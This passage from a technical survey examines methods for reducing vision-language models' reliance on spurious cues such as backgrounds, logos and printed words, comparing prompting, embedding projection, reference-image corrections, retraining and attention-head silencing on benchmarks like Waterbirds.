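so a template can score highly for many images simply because it places the two labels far apart. The labels could be far apart because of feathers and beaks, or because of forests and lakes. Ye and colleagues found that one template dominated the selection in each dataset, as we would expect if the distance between the labels mattered more than the individual image. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, it was "a bright photo of a {label}." They suggest that "bright" is neutral and directs the model to the object, but they didn't test this.

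The evidence for the score is a positive correlation, across templates, between separation and worst-group accuracy. The paper shows this for all five encoders, but only on CelebA. On Waterbirds, SAGE did worse than a random template with RN-50 and about the same with ALIGN. The assumption therefore seems to hold for hair colour and for some encoders on birds, but a user can't tell in advance whether it will hold for a new task. Waterbirds would allow a more direct test because its birds are cut-outs. Researchers could paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and check whether its scores change less with templates that have a wide separation.

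### Describing the visible artifact

The prompt can also mention something that a program has found in the image. Earlier work did this for written words. If someone writes "cat" on a photo of a dog, the prompt for the correct label becomes "a photo of a dog with cat written on it", so the written word matches that prompt too. Qraitem and colleagues extended the method to graphics in their 2025 study of web artifacts. A text-recognition program reads any words, a detector finds logos and other symbols, and a captioning model describes them, for example as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". The description then goes into the prompt. LLaVA (2023) needs no separate programs because the user can ask it to describe any artifacts.

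This lowered the success rate of all three kinds of artifact. Printed words remained the most effective, and graphics without text lost the least. A description of such a graphic may leave out the feature that misleads the model. For instance, if a brown logo makes the model more likely to predict "brown hair", the caption "a round company logo" leaves out the colour.

Qraitem and colleagues report the reduction as "up to 15% relative to standard prompts", which could mean 15 percentage points or 15% of the original rate. If an artifact misleads the model in 80% of cases, the first reading would lower that rate to 65% and the second to 68%. If it misleads the model in 40% of cases, the rate would fall to 25% or 34%. Under either reading, 15% is the largest reduction, and most of the artifacts' effect remains.

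The experiment measures only how often the artifacts succeed, so it doesn't show whether the longer prompts reduce accuracy on images without artifacts. It also doesn't compare the descriptions with irrelevant ones of the same length, which might have weakened the artifacts' effect too.

### Warnings and reasoning

A multimodal language model can follow instructions, so a user can tell it to ignore the background. Hosseini and colleagues tested five prompting strategies on three models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-1.6. The simplest is to ask the question in three wordings and take the majority answer. Another is to ask the model to describe the most prominent objects before it answers. A third is to ask for a description of all objects and give a general warning about misleading backgrounds, and a fourth adds GPT-4's list of possible cues to that warning. The last is to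 name only the strongest cue that SpurLens had found for the object and tell the model that this cue doesn't prove whether the object is there.

They measured recognition on HardImageNet. For false "yes" answers, they used Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 images for each of 100 classes that show a cue but not the object, and compared these with random ImageNet images. The table gives the gaps between images with and without the cue, averaged over the three models from their figures:

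| Prompt | Recognition gap (points) | Gap in false "yes" answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Majority of three wordings | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Description first, then the question | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| Description with a general warning | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Description with a list of possible cues | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| Warning about the strongest cue | 8.2 | 6.8 |

No strategy clearly reduced both gaps. Asking for a description first more than halved the gap in false "yes" answers but nearly doubled the recognition gap. A small object may not count as prominent, so the model leaves it out of the description and then answers that it is absent. The general warning raised the share of false "yes" answers from 11.0% to 18.7% on images with the cue but without the object. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that telling a model to look for details may strengthen its reliance on the cue.

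A long list of warnings can also make a model miss objects that are present. With the list, Llama-3.2 recognised 73.3% of objects accompanied by the cue, down from 95.1%, and 63.2% of those without it, down from 84.7%, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Majority voting was the only strategy that improved every measure, but the improvements were small, and the recognition test covers only 15 classes.

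Prompting did eliminate some errors. On completely black images, Qwen2-VL had answered "yes" 3.3% of the time and Llama-3.2 7.0%. Both majority voting and the initial description reduced these rates to zero. These errors can't come from anything in the picture, so it makes sense that changing the text can remove them.

Explaining the label was not enough to stop the models relying on the background either. In a separate test on Waterbirds, the prompt listed the kinds of bird that count as waterbirds and asked whether the image contained one. Qwen2-VL still correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land but only 64.0% of those on water. LLaVA recognised 59.3% of waterbirds on water and 13.2% of those on land.

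### Warnings in multiple-choice questions

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, obtained better results with a warning. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, from the mistakes of GPT-4o (2024) on existing multiple-choice questions about images:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
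3. For each accepted error, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
4. A question stayed in the benchmark if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella misleads the model into answering that it is raining.

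Yang and colleagues compared three prompts on GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-11B (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (January 2025). In one, they told the model to give only the letter of the answer, and in another, they told it to think step by step. In the cue-aware prompt, they told the model that the image may contain spurious features and asked it to describe them, then answer without using them. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 40.7%.

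| Model and prompt | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 16.1 | 42.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0 | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, cue-aware | 41.9 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.2, answer only | 35.5 | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.2, step by step | 33.1 | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.2, cue-aware | 50.0 | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, answer only | 37.9 | 41.8 | 70.2 |
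| Qwen2.5-VL, step by step | 37.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, cue-aware | 51.6 | 56.9 | 72.2 |

On the generated pictures, models scored 8 to 14 points higher with the cue-aware prompt than with the step-by-step prompt. Both prompts let the models write before answering, so the difference probably comes from the warning in the cue-aware prompt. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, which suggests that the models didn't just reject their first answer.

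The improvement over the answer-only prompt is less certain. The original photographs used to test GPT-4o were chosen from those it had got wrong, so almost any change of prompt would raise its score on them. For Llama-3.2, the same paper's main evaluation reports 42.6% on the generated pictures with the answer-only prompt, not 29.8%. Measured from 42.6%, the gain from the cue-aware prompt is about 10 points instead of 23.

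Models trained to reason before answering did only slightly better than GPT-4o in the main evaluation. On the generated pictures, o4-mini scored 51.5% and o3 50.0% (both from April 2025), compared with 47.0% for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After training on generated pictures of other cues, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the original photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The cue-aware prompt raised accuracy by less but did not cause this drop on ordinary questions.

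The type of question may explain why warnings helped here but not in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues. If a warning makes a model answer "no" more often to yes-or-no questions, it prevents some false detections but causes the model to miss more real objects. When the options are "sunny" and "rainy", a model that ignores the umbrella can still use the sunlight. A warning also can't help when a model misses an object because the usual cue is absent, such as a keyboard with no wrist rest beside it.

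Neither set of prompting tests includes a model from 2026. Hosseini and colleagues didn't try the five strategies on Qwen-3.5-9B, the newest model in their search for cues.

### When the image encoder carries the association

In the open models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, the image encoder does not receive the question. An instruction can change how the language model uses the image embeddings, but not the embeddings themselves. If pictures of desks with and without a small keyboard have almost the same embeddings, no wording can make the model answer correctly about both.

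Hosseini and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the encoder because classifiers they trained on Qwen2-VL's embeddings had a similar average gap to the full model. They averaged the embeddings of all patches in an image and trained one classifier per class, using 100 to 600 images of the class and up to seven times as many other images. They held out the 100 images with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest to measure the gap. They call the encoder "largely responsible" for the bias in one passage and "partially responsible" in another.

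The weaker claim fits the evidence better. HardImageNet consists of classes with strong cues, so a classifier trained on its images would learn to use those cues even if the encoder represented object and cue equally well. The gap also shrank as the training set grew, so at least some of the information that seemed missing was in the embeddings, and the classifiers trained on fewer images had failed to use it. Training the classifiers on images in which the cue appears equally often with and without the object would distinguish the two explanations. If the gap disappeared, the encoder would have kept the evidence, and the problem would be how the rest of the model weighs it.

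## Removing the cue from the embeddings

If an image's embedding represents both the object and the cue, a user can try to subtract the cue before comparing the image with the labels. This takes a few arithmetic operations on an embedding that a CLIP-type model has already computed. In principle, it also works for cues that cropping and masking can't remove, such as a watermark across the object. The difficulty is finding which part of the embedding represents the cue.

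### Projection in two dimensions

Let v be a direction of length 1 that represents the cue. The dot product x · v measures how far an image embedding x points in that direction. Projection replaces x by

x′ = x − (x · v) v

The result has no component along v, while everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for the bird's shape (positive for a waterbird) and one for the background (positive for water). Because waterbirds usually appear on water in the training data, the text embedding of "waterbird" is (0.7, 0.7) and that of "landbird" is (−0.7, −0.7). The model labels an image "waterbird" whenever the image's two numbers add up to more than zero. An image of a waterbird on land with the embedding (0.4, −0.9) has a sum of −0.5, so the model labels it "landbird". Removing the background axis, v = (0, 1), changes the embedding to (0.4,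 0), and the model labels the image "waterbird".

In practice, nobody knows the direction exactly. The text embedding of "water" may well lean towards "waterbird", which could give an estimated direction of (0.6, 0.8). This has a cosine of 0.6 with the shape axis. Removing it from a pure shape signal of (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so 80% of the shape signal survives. That sounds tolerable, but the sums for four images show otherwise:

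| Image | Position | No correction | Exact direction removed | Estimated direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (0.4, −0.9) | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Landbird on land | (−0.4, −0.9) | −1.30 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird on water | (0.4, 0.9) | 1.30 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Landbird on water | (−0.4, 0.9) | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.17 |

With the estimated direction, the model classifies both birds on land as waterbirds and both birds on water as landbirds. The background still determines every answer, but the association is reversed. The model now correctly classifies the two unusual combinations, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water, but gets the two familiar ones wrong.

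It makes little difference whether the user corrects the image embedding or the text embedding t, because

(x − (x · v) v) · t = x · t − (x · v)(v · t) = x · (t − (t · v) v)

Projecting the cue direction out of the image embeddings gives the same scores as projecting it out of the text embeddings, unless the user then rescales the embeddings to length 1. Rescaling an image embedding multiplies its scores for all labels by the same factor, but rescaling the text embeddings can multiply each label's scores by a different factor. Without rescaling, where the direction comes from therefore matters more than which embeddings it is removed from.

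### Directions from prompts and from a language model

The simplest source is a prompt that names only the cue, such as "a photo with a water background". *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), by Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, takes this approach and corrects the text embeddings. If the columns of a matrix V are the embeddings of several such prompts, projection removes all their directions at once:

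t′ = t − V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ t

A regularisation step then keeps the corrected prompts close together in the embedding space. The method needs no images, but it assumes that the text direction for water matches the direction in which water in an image shifts that image's embedding.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) compares this method with several others. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 58.6% with ViT-L/14 and from 35.4% to 64.8% with ResNet-50, where it outperformed every other method tested. But on photographs of skin lesions, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.2% to 21.4%.

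Another text-side method, "ideal words", combines each label with every background and averages the resulting embeddings so that no background dominates. It does not use projection. With ViT-L/14, it reached 64.2% accuracy in the worst group and raised average accuracy from 83.7% to 87.7%.

RoboShot (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) asks a language model which features are likely to mislead and which are likely to help. It turns the answers into text embeddings, removes the harmful directions from the image embedding by projection, and strengthens the helpful ones. The user no longer has to name the cue, but the method depends on the language model's guess, as in SpurLens. PRISM (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to guide the projection.

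In tests by Lu and colleagues, RoboShot's projection raised worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 from 31.9% to 45.2% but lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 64.4%. With ResNet-50 both measures fell, to 26.6% in the worst group and 69.1% on average. One possible reason, as in the two-dimensional example, is that removing a direction that overlaps with the bird's shape improves accuracy on unusual combinations but reduces it on familiar ones, which may be far more numerous.

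### Shifting instead of projecting

Lu and colleagues propose a different correction, TIE (text prompt based image embedding translation). It subtracts the same amount from every image with the same background:

x′ = x − λₐ vₐ

Here vₐ is the text embedding of background a, scaled to length 1, and λₐ is the average of x · vₐ over images with that background. Projection would instead subtract each image's own x · vₐ.

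The difference between shifting and projection matters when the estimated direction is inaccurate. In the two-dimensional example, the estimated direction for land is (−0.6, −0.8). The landbird on land has a component of 0.96 along it and the waterbird on land has 0.48, so the average is 0.72. Subtracting 0.72 times the direction moves the landbird to about (0.03, −0.32) and the waterbird to about (0.83, −0.32). Their coordinates sum to −0.29 and 0.51, so the model classifies both correctly, and by symmetry it does the same for both birds on water. Shifting preserves the difference between the landbird and the waterbird, part of which projection erased by subtracting more from the landbird.

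Lu and colleagues justify the shift with a simple statistical model in which each embedding has one coordinate for the cue, one for the object, and noise. The cue coordinate varies around +1 or −1 depending on the background, and the object coordinate varies around +1 or −1 depending on the label. If all groups count equally, the best shift for each background moves that background's average cue coordinate to zero. In this model, projection does better than TIE only when the estimated direction is almost perfect.

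Ideally, the average λₐ would give waterbirds and landbirds equal weight, but this requires knowing which kind of bird each image shows. Lu and colleagues instead average over all images with the background. If 95% of the land images in the example showed landbirds, λ would rise from 0.72 to 0.94, and the model would narrowly mistake the landbird on land for a waterbird. Lu and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of bird differ in their average component and found no significant difference (p = 0.78 for one encoder and 0.40 for another). The test doesn't prove that the averages are equal, but when they varied λ, the estimated value was close to the best one.

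TIE also requires the true background of every test image, which a user would rarely have. A second version, TIE*, uses CLIP to predict the background from the prompts. A wrong prediction moves the embedding in the wrong direction, so TIE* performs much worse. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% for TIE and 61.6% for TIE*, slightly below the 64.2% for ideal words. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 34.1% with TIE*, about the same as without it.

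Better guesses close most of this gap. When Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,000 images labelled by background and used its guesses with ViT-B/32, the result nearly matched TIE's. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompts, and for TIE* with ViT-L/14 it ranged from 45.9% to 65.3% across nine combinations of template and description. General words such as "fluid" and "ground" did worst, and averaging several specific ones, such as "sea", "lake" and "river", did best.

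### Imagining the object in other places

A text prompt describes water in general, not the particular lake in a photo. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* estimates the background from the image itself. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, describe a procedure for encoders that are vision transformers:

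1. The method splits the image embedding into the contributions that each patch makes through the encoder's attention layers.
2. It compares each contribution with every label. A patch that matches a label gets a high weight as part of the object, and a patch that matches none gets a high weight as background.
3. Weighted averages of the contributions give an object embedding o and a background embedding b.
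4. For each label, the method subtracts the score of b from the score of the whole image.
5. It mixes o with the embeddings of many other scenes zₘ, which gives α o + (1 − α) zₘ. It scores each mixture, subtracts the score of zₘ alone, and averages the results.
6. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from steps 4 and 5.

Step 4 removes what the background alone would contribute to a label, while step 5 estimates whether the label would still be the top prediction if the object were in other scenes. These scenes can be photographs from a scene collection, backgrounds from other images in the same batch, or 400 text descriptions written by a language model.

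Using backgrounds from the batch with ViT-L/14 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 52.5% to 85.7% and average accuracy from 75.7% to 90.7%. The backgrounds have to be real scenes. With random vectors instead, average accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell from 77.2% to 59.9%.

The gains on unfamiliar combinations came with a loss on a familiar one. With ViT-L/14 and described scenes, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 94.0% for landbirds on water and from 71.0% to 83.0% for waterbirds on land. But it fell from 92.5% to 80.8% for waterbirds on water, which became the new worst group. Peng and colleagues write that their method maintains or improves accuracy on familiar pairs, but in their own results, accuracy for waterbirds on water fell with three of the four encoders.

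The version that uses photographs also relies on knowledge of the benchmark. Its scenes come from Places, which also supplied the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Peng and colleagues looked at those backgrounds and picked 16 scene categories by hand, including bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. The version that uses other images in the batch avoids this problem and did better in the worst group with ViT-L/14, but its answer for one photo depends on which others are in the batch.

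UrbanCars is a harder test because it adds an object to each picture as a second misleading cue, alongside the background. With ViT-B/16 and described scenes, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 48.0% when the background was misleading and from 70.0% to 78.0% when the object was. Reducing one cue did not strengthen the other here, unlike in the training experiments by Li and colleagues. But 48.0% is no better than guessing between two types of car, and with ViT-L/14 the gain on misleading backgrounds was only about 3 points.

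Step 2 may explain why some of the dependence remains. It assumes that a background patch matches none of the labels, but a cue misleads the model because it does match one. If a patch of forest strongly resembles "landbird" in the embedding space, the method will count it as part of the bird.

### Comparing an image with labelled examples

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the similarity scores instead of changing the embeddings. Its method, DAT, is based on the observation that CLIP's embeddings are spread unevenly, with common combinations of object and background near the centre and rare ones further out. A waterbird on land may therefore be closer to the wrong prompt even though it looks like other waterbirds on land.

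DAT therefore needs reference images for every combination of label y and background a. For a new image z, it finds the k nearest reference images in each group and computes how isolated z is:

D(z) = average over the k neighbours of [distance from z to its k-th neighbour / distance from that neighbour to its own k-th neighbour]

A value near 1 means that z fits in with the group, and a larger value means that it lies outside. The method divides the similarity s between the image and the group's prompt by a power of this number:

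s′ = s / (D + ε)^λ

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The final step compares the corrected scores, along with an average for each label, and picks the label with the highest value.

An invented example of a waterbird on land shows how strong the correction is. The image has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a landbird in land" and 0.24 with "a photo of a waterbird in land". Its isolation is 1.06 among the landbirds and 1.02 among the waterbirds. With λ = 10, the value used for Waterbirds, the corrected scores are 0.27 / 1.06¹⁰ = 0.15 for landbird and 0.24 / 1.02¹⁰ = 0.20 for waterbird, so the image is classified as a waterbird. A difference of just over 1% between the two isolation values would have cancelled landbird's higher similarity. At this setting, the reference images may influence the answer more than the prompts do.

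DAT's use of labelled reference images makes its good results less surprising. With ViT-L/14, it reached 83.3% accuracy in the worst group and 89.6% on average. On Waterbirds it uses 56 reference images per group, 224 in total. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A second version, DAT*, has CLIP guess the backgrounds but still sorts the reference images by their true class. It reached 79.8% in the worst group. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare both versions only with methods that don't use labelled examples in this way. A simple classifier trained on the same 224 embeddings would show how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from the density correction.

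The reference images don't have to be labelled perfectly. When the researchers assigned 15% of them to the wrong group, worst-group accuracy stayed within about a point of its original value for all three encoders. But the method doesn't always help, and on CelebA with ViT-B/32 it lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 78.5%.

### Retraining the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Subtracting a background from an image's embedding makes sense only if the encoder roughly adds the background to the object. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested this in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* by pasting objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 composite images. They measured the cosine similarity between each composite's embedding and the sum of its two parts' embeddings. With ViT-B/16, the average was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. It was between 0.66 and 0.75 for encoders trained without text.

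These values support the assumption, but they are probably inflated. Embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated images can have a fairly high cosine similarity. Any three images with pairwise cosines of 0.8 would score 0.84 on this measure. Comparing each composite with the sum for a different object and background would show how much of the score comes from this general similarity.

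Zaazou and Thomas use the additive structure to train a new encoder. They paste one object onto many random backgrounds and average the embeddings, so that the backgrounds contribute only a constant that doesn't depend on the object. This average becomes the object's anchor, and they train the encoder to map the object to its anchor on any background. The method needs cut-out objects but no group labels, and using 50 objects gave results within 3 points of using about 5,000.

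Zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.3% to 72.1% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2. A simple classifier trained on top of either model had worst-group accuracy above 90%, even when every training image had the matching background. The gain carried over to real photographs from CounterAnimal, where SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy in telling bramblings from bulbuls rose from 36.3% to 56.7%.

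In one control experiment, they replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on a synthetic test set similar to the training data, but it fell to 11.7% on real photographs. A high score on the pasted birds in Waterbirds therefore doesn't guarantee that a method works on ordinary photographs.

This training permanently reduces the encoder's ability to recognise backgrounds, unlike a correction at inference time. A user who later wants to find pictures of lakes would need the original model. Zaazou and Thomas also acknowledge that the method can't help when the cue is part of the object, as in CelebA.

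### Results on Waterbirds

The table gives accuracy before and after each correction. The last column lists what each method needs besides the text of the labels and cues.

| Method | Encoder | Figures from | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Prompts | ViT-L/14 | Lu and colleagues | 31.9 to 58.6 | 83.7 to 86.3 | Nothing |
| Ideal words | ViT-L/14 | Lu and colleagues | 31.9 to 64.2 | 83.7 to 87.7 | Nothing |
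| RoboShot | ViT-L/14 | Lu and colleagues | 31.9 to 45.2 | 83.7 to 64.4 | A language model |
| RoboShot | ViT-B/16 | Zaazou and Thomas | 51.3 to 58.0 | 74.5 to 76.3 | A language model |
| TIE | ViT-L/14 | Lu and colleagues | 31.9 to 78.8 | 83.7 to 84.1 | True background of each test image, and images to estimate λ |
| TIE* | ViT-L/14 | Lu and colleagues | 31.9 to 61.6 | 83.7 to 79.0 | Unlabelled images to estimate λ |
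| Counterfactual calibration, scenes from the batch | ViT-L/14 | Peng and colleagues | 52.5 to 85.7 | 75.7 to 90.7 | Other test images, access to the encoder's layers |
| Counterfactual calibration, described scenes | ViT-L/14 | Peng and colleagues | 52.5 to 80.8 | 75.7 to 91.9 | A language model, access to the encoder's layers |
| DAT | ViT-L/14 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9 to 83.3 | 83.7 to 89.6 | Images labelled by class and background |
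| DAT* | ViT-L/14 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9 to 79.8 | 83.7 to 87.9 | Images labelled by class |
| Background-invariant training | ViT-B/16 | Zaazou and Thomas | 51.3 to 72.1 | 74.5 to 87.3 | Cut-out objects and retraining |

From the same baseline of 31.9%, the methods that use labels (TIE, DAT and DAT*) reached 79% to 83% in the worst group, while those without labels reached 45% to 64%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues consider DAT zero-shot because it never changes the model's weights. They also point out that earlier methods used extra data, since the public code for TIE estimates λ from the benchmark's training images and one variant of RoboShot uses a small labelled validation set. But DAT and DAT* need example images, so they aren't zero-shot for a user who has only a list of labels.

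Counterfactual calibration is the exception, reaching more than 80% without labels. However, Peng and colleagues used 80 prompts per label and encoders trained on LAION-2B, and their ViT-L/14 scored 52.5% in the worst group before correction. Lu and colleagues' encoder, also called ViT-L/14, started at only 31.9%. A direct comparison would require running all the methods on the same weights with the same prompts.

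The corrected figures vary between papers too. For PerceptionCLIP with ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues report 54.1% in the worst group, while Peng and colleagues report 70.7%, or 75.1% with more detailed prompts. TIE* did worse on average in the tests of SAGE than in those by Lu and colleagues.

One disagreement looks like a copying error. For RoboShot with ResNet-50, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list 69.6% in the worst group and 96.1% on average, whereas Lu and colleagues report 26.6% and 69.1%. Both papers give a gap of 42.45 points between the two measures, which fits only the lower figures. For Biased Prompts with the same encoder, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list 60.8% where Lu and colleagues report 64.8%, and the printed gap again fits the figure from Lu and colleagues. Using 64.8% reduces DAT's claimed lead with ResNet-50 from about 14 points to about 10.

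A correction's effect on average accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the method, so a correction that helps one encoder may harm another. TIE* lowered average accuracy by 4.7 points with ViT-L/14 but raised it by 8.4 with ViT-B/32, whose uncorrected average was much lower. With ALIGN, TIE* lowered the average by 5.6 points and RoboShot by 18.9, and RoboShot also reduced worst-group accuracy from 47.5% to 41.0%.

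### Known backgrounds and mined cues

Nearly all these tests use cues researchers already knew about, such as land and water, gender, or the region shown in a satellite image. None uses logos found by SLANT or scenes found by DASH, and none covers a multimodal language model. CounterAnimal comes closest to a mined set of backgrounds, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which backgrounds counted as hard.

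The cue most like a logo is the colour patch that appears beside some harmless skin lesions in a medical dataset. No malignant lesions in the dataset have the patch, so a model can learn to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. With prompts stating whether a patch was present, TIE* raised the worst-group accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for medical images, from 42.2% to 61.1%, and its average accuracy by about 1.5 points. These methods can therefore work on small artifacts if someone has found them and can describe them.

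Lu and colleagues also examined a Waterbirds image with a prominent watermark. When they used the prompt "a photo with a water background" for the correction, the model's attention stayed on the watermark. When they used "a photo with a watermark", its attention moved to the bird. This is only one image, and a heat map doesn't measure accuracy, but it illustrates the general problem that correcting for one cue does nothing about another that the prompt doesn't name.

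A mined logo is harder to name than a watermark, because "a photo with a logo" describes all logos, while SLANT found that the effect depends on the particular one. A user could instead estimate the direction from images, by pasting the logo onto many photos and averaging the change in their embeddings. But the search selects logos because they move images towards the target label, so their directions will tend to overlap with the difference between the labels, which the model needs.

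Removing many such directions at once would do more damage. Suppose each logo's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the difference between two labels, and the directions are otherwise orthogonal to each other. Projecting out one of them leaves 80% of that difference, as in the two-dimensional example. Projecting out ten leaves 1 / √(1 + 10 × 0.5625), or 39%, and projecting out all 50 logos from one search leaves 19%. A safer method would be to correct only the images that contain a particular logo, by subtracting the average amount that the logo adds to an embedding. This would require a detector for the logo, and images in which the detector missed it would not be corrected.

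## Suppressing attention heads and learned features inside the encoder

An encoder's final embedding mixes the cue and the object into one list of numbers, so a correction applied there has to separate them. Earlier in the computation, the contributions that different parts of the encoder make to the embedding are still separate. If a few of these parts supply most of the cue, a user can switch them off and leave the rest unchanged.

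### What an attention head adds

A vision transformer keeps one vector for each patch of the image and an extra one, the class token, which becomes the image embedding after the last layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, typically 12 or 16. A head spreads a total weight of 1 over the patches and the class token, averages their vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by a matrix of its own and adds the result to the class token. Each layer also has a small network, the MLP, that makes its own addition. The result is

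final class token = starting value + sum of the heads' additions + sum of the MLPs' additions

To silence a head, a program replaces its output with zero, or with its average over many images, and then runs the rest of the encoder. Suppose a photo shows a dog beside a note with the word "cat", and three heads affect the lead of "dog" over "cat". One responds to body shape and adds 0.03, another responds to fur and adds 0.01, and the third responds to written words and subtracts 0.06. The lead is −0.02, so the model predicts "cat". Replacing the third head's output with zero raises the lead to +0.04, which changes the prediction to "dog". In a real encoder, later layers take the altered class token as input, so their outputs change too, and the total effect can only be measured by testing on images.

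Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) described attention heads in words by comparing their outputs on a large set of images with the embeddings of many short texts. Several heads specialised, for example in colours, numbers or geographic locations. A user can then suppress the heads whose descriptions concern the background. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, repeated this on Waterbirds with a ViT-L/14 encoder. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.0% and average accuracy from 73.5% to 81.8%.

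*Debiasing CLIP* (2025), by Yeo, Mao and colleagues, turned the idea into a procedure called Locate-Then-Correct. The procedure compares the contributions of attention heads to find heads that carry a background or gender cue, then suppresses them. It also looks for heads that carry evidence for the label and uses projection to strengthen their contributions.

### Dyslexify and the heads that respond to written words

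CLIP learns to recognise written words because many web captions repeat the text in the picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched for the attention heads responsible in five sizes of OpenCLIP. They printed the name of a wrong class on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on the class token after every layer, one to predict the object and the other the printed word.

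The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved steeply in the second half of the encoder and exceeded 99% accuracy by the encoder's end in all five models. Both probes improved after the attention heads' outputs were added and tended to get worse after the MLPs, so the search focused on heads.

A probe can show that the class token contains the word, but not which heads put it there. To find them, Hufe and colleagues used three steps:

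1. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text.
2. Starting with the highest share, they silenced one head at a time and kept it silenced only if accuracy rose on images with misleading words.
3. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by a full point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

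A head that always attends most to the bottom edge of a picture would also score highly in the first step. The second step should skip such a head, but that step requires images with class labels.

They also tested whether the selected heads cause the mistakes. In these heads, they moved varying amounts of attention from the patches to the class token. The more attention they moved, the less often the printed word determined the prediction.

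The table compares the encoders before and after silencing. It also includes a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words and a program blurs them. The last two columns give accuracy at choosing, from a short list, the word shown in a picture. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Heads silenced | Misleading words, before | Misleading words, after | Misleading words, blurred | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Word recognition, before | Word recognition, after |
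|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Silencing the heads raised accuracy on images with misleading words by 17 to 22 points and changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by less than one point. On two other collections, of food and aircraft, the largest losses were 1.2 and 1.7 points, both with ViT-L. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs showing real objects with written notes stuck to them.

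Blurring did better with every encoder, by almost 11 points with ViT-G, and left accuracy on ordinary images within 0.3 points of the original. This comparison covers only words printed in three common fonts, which a text detector should find easily, though it might miss a scrawled note. Blurring also requires running the detector on every image, whereas silencing adds no computation once someone has found the heads.

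The number of heads searched is unclear. Hufe and colleagues give ViT-L a total of 288 heads, which would be 12 in each of its 24 layers, but Gentile and colleagues list 16 per layer, or 384 in total. Either the total of 288 is a miscount, or the search left out a quarter of the heads and may have missed better ones.

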